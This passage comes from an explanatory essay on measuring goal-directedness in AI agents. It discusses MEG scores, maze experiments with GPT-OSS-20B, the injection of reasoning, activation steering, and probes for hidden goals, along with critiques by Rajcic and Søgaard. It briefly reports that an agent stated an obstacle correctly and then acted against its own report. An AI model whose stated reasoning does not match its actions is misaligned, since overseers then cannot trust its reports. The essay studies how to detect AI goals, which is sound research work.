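The values have no fixed unit, and Okcu and colleagues fitted them separately before and after the reasoning. Doubling all the values would double the gap, a problem that MEG avoids by adjusting β. A change of units can't explain the whole result, because it would have moved the gap and the value of knowing the state in the same direction. A bigger weakness is that the fitted values predicted only 29.2 per cent of held-out moves correctly before the reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it, when guessing would get 25. When the agent departs from these values,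 it may be acting inconsistently, or the values may be wrong.

The causal experiments are more convincing. The researchers stopped the model at points in its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second-favourite move was correct. This sentence changed the model's preferred move every time when the model had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5 per cent of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the move 9.6 per cent of the time. When the model was given reasoning from a different decision, it favoured that decision's action, with a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, over its own original action, with a probability of 0.13 to 0.17.

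Editing the activations had far less effect. A probe could detect how settled the model was on a move from the activations at the last twelve tokens of its reasoning. Pushing those activations towards a target action produced that action in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing the activations at all twelve tokens with those from another decision succeeded in at most 20.8 per cent of cases. Okcu and colleagues note that other edits might work, so the information the probe detected may still play a part in the choice.

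A belief or goal read by a probe is therefore one more hypothesis for a goal-directedness score to test, like a goal guessed from behaviour. In three cases the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it, so an observer who had predicted the move from the report would have been wrong.

### Utility functions over hidden states

In MEG, the observer chooses the target variables, which could be *hidden states* (the activations that pass from layer to layer) instead of facts about the world. This would suit the short-sighted mouse, because the utility function could favour reaching the cheese as the mouse represents it. It would also help with a chat model that receives no information about the results of its replies. The goal "the tenant has paid" would then depend on whether the model represents the tenant as having paid, and the text of the conversation can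 affect that even if nobody pays.

The triviality problem returns unless the observer restricts the utility function. The text so far determines a model's hidden states exactly, so a utility function that can depend on them in any way can reward any text. The problem is clearest at the last layer, where the model computes its next-token probabilities by combining the final hidden state with a list of weights for each token. A utility function that can use the same weights can reproduce the log-likelihood goal, for which MEG measures only how predictable the output is.

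One restriction is to require the utility to be a weighted sum of a middle layer's activations. Okcu and colleagues fit values of this type, with a soft-optimal rule over the next state, so their result suggests how well this might work. The fitted values predicted the agent's move 45.2 per cent of the time. A forecast with that accuracy that divides the remaining probability evenly among the other three moves is 0.10 nats better than uniform guessing, out of a possible 1.39. The same kind of values fitted a perfect planner's moves much better. The hidden states therefore contain a good deal about the task, but a simple function of them explains little of what this agent does.

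A weighted sum also takes many bits to describe. GPT-OSS-20B has 2,880 activations per token at each layer, so even one bit per weight takes 2,880 bits. The maze has 142 possible states, and a table listing a move for each takes 284 bits. On a compression score, this utility function could score better than the table only if the same weights also predicted the agent's moves in many other mazes.

### Can anyone list the goals?

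Rajcic and Søgaard object to behavioural scores because nobody can say exactly where one goal ends and another begins. The same objection applies to probes. Training a probe for the goal "cheese" requires examples of systems that have that goal and systems that have a different one, which assumes that goals can be separated into a list and that each has a recognisable trace inside the system.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt both assumptions. Two systems, or two parts of a single system, may pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be pursuing cheese, although nothing inside it represents cheese. They cite a study in which mouse brain cells tracked progress through a task, whatever the goal.

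They also trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and tested whether a probe could tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a network doesn't directly encode its goal. They accept that the type of probe might be to blame, but argue that the failure has a deeper cause. The result is weak evidence against the other probes in this section, because those read activations while a model processes a known text, and raw weights are much harder to interpret.

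The more serious worry is that researchers can only test for goals they have thought to list. In the maze study, the researchers chose the goal square and trained a probe to find it. The same method would not have revealed a preference for keys, because nobody would have thought to train a probe for it. That preference showed up in behaviour once the researchers put a useless key in the maze.

For reasons like these, they deny that goal-directedness has an objective measure. On this view, several accounts of a system's goals can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

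The best reply accepts that a score depends on the observer's choices but points out that whether a prediction succeeds does not. Suppose the cheese has always been on the left and a mouse has always gone there. One observer says that the mouse wants cheese, and another says that it goes left. Both accounts fit every trial so far, so the record favours neither. The cheese is then moved to the right, and before the trial each observer gives a probability of 0.95 to the move their account predicts. If the mouse goes left, the second observer's log loss is 0.05 nats and the first's is 3.00. Neither observer can change that result by choosing a different framework afterwards.

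Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools in this way, provided that people state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings. If two accounts of a goal make the same predictions everywhere, as "cheese" and "cheddar" do for a mouse that only ever meets cheddar, either is good enough for predicting the system. If their predictions differ in some case, someone has to test that case. The bounds of Bellot and colleagues show that without it, both accounts may fit all the data. For a language model, the observer would fix the list of goals, fit the forecast on one set of situations, and publish it before running the model on another set. The text games that gave the same personas three different stories came close to such a test, and most of the personas failed it.
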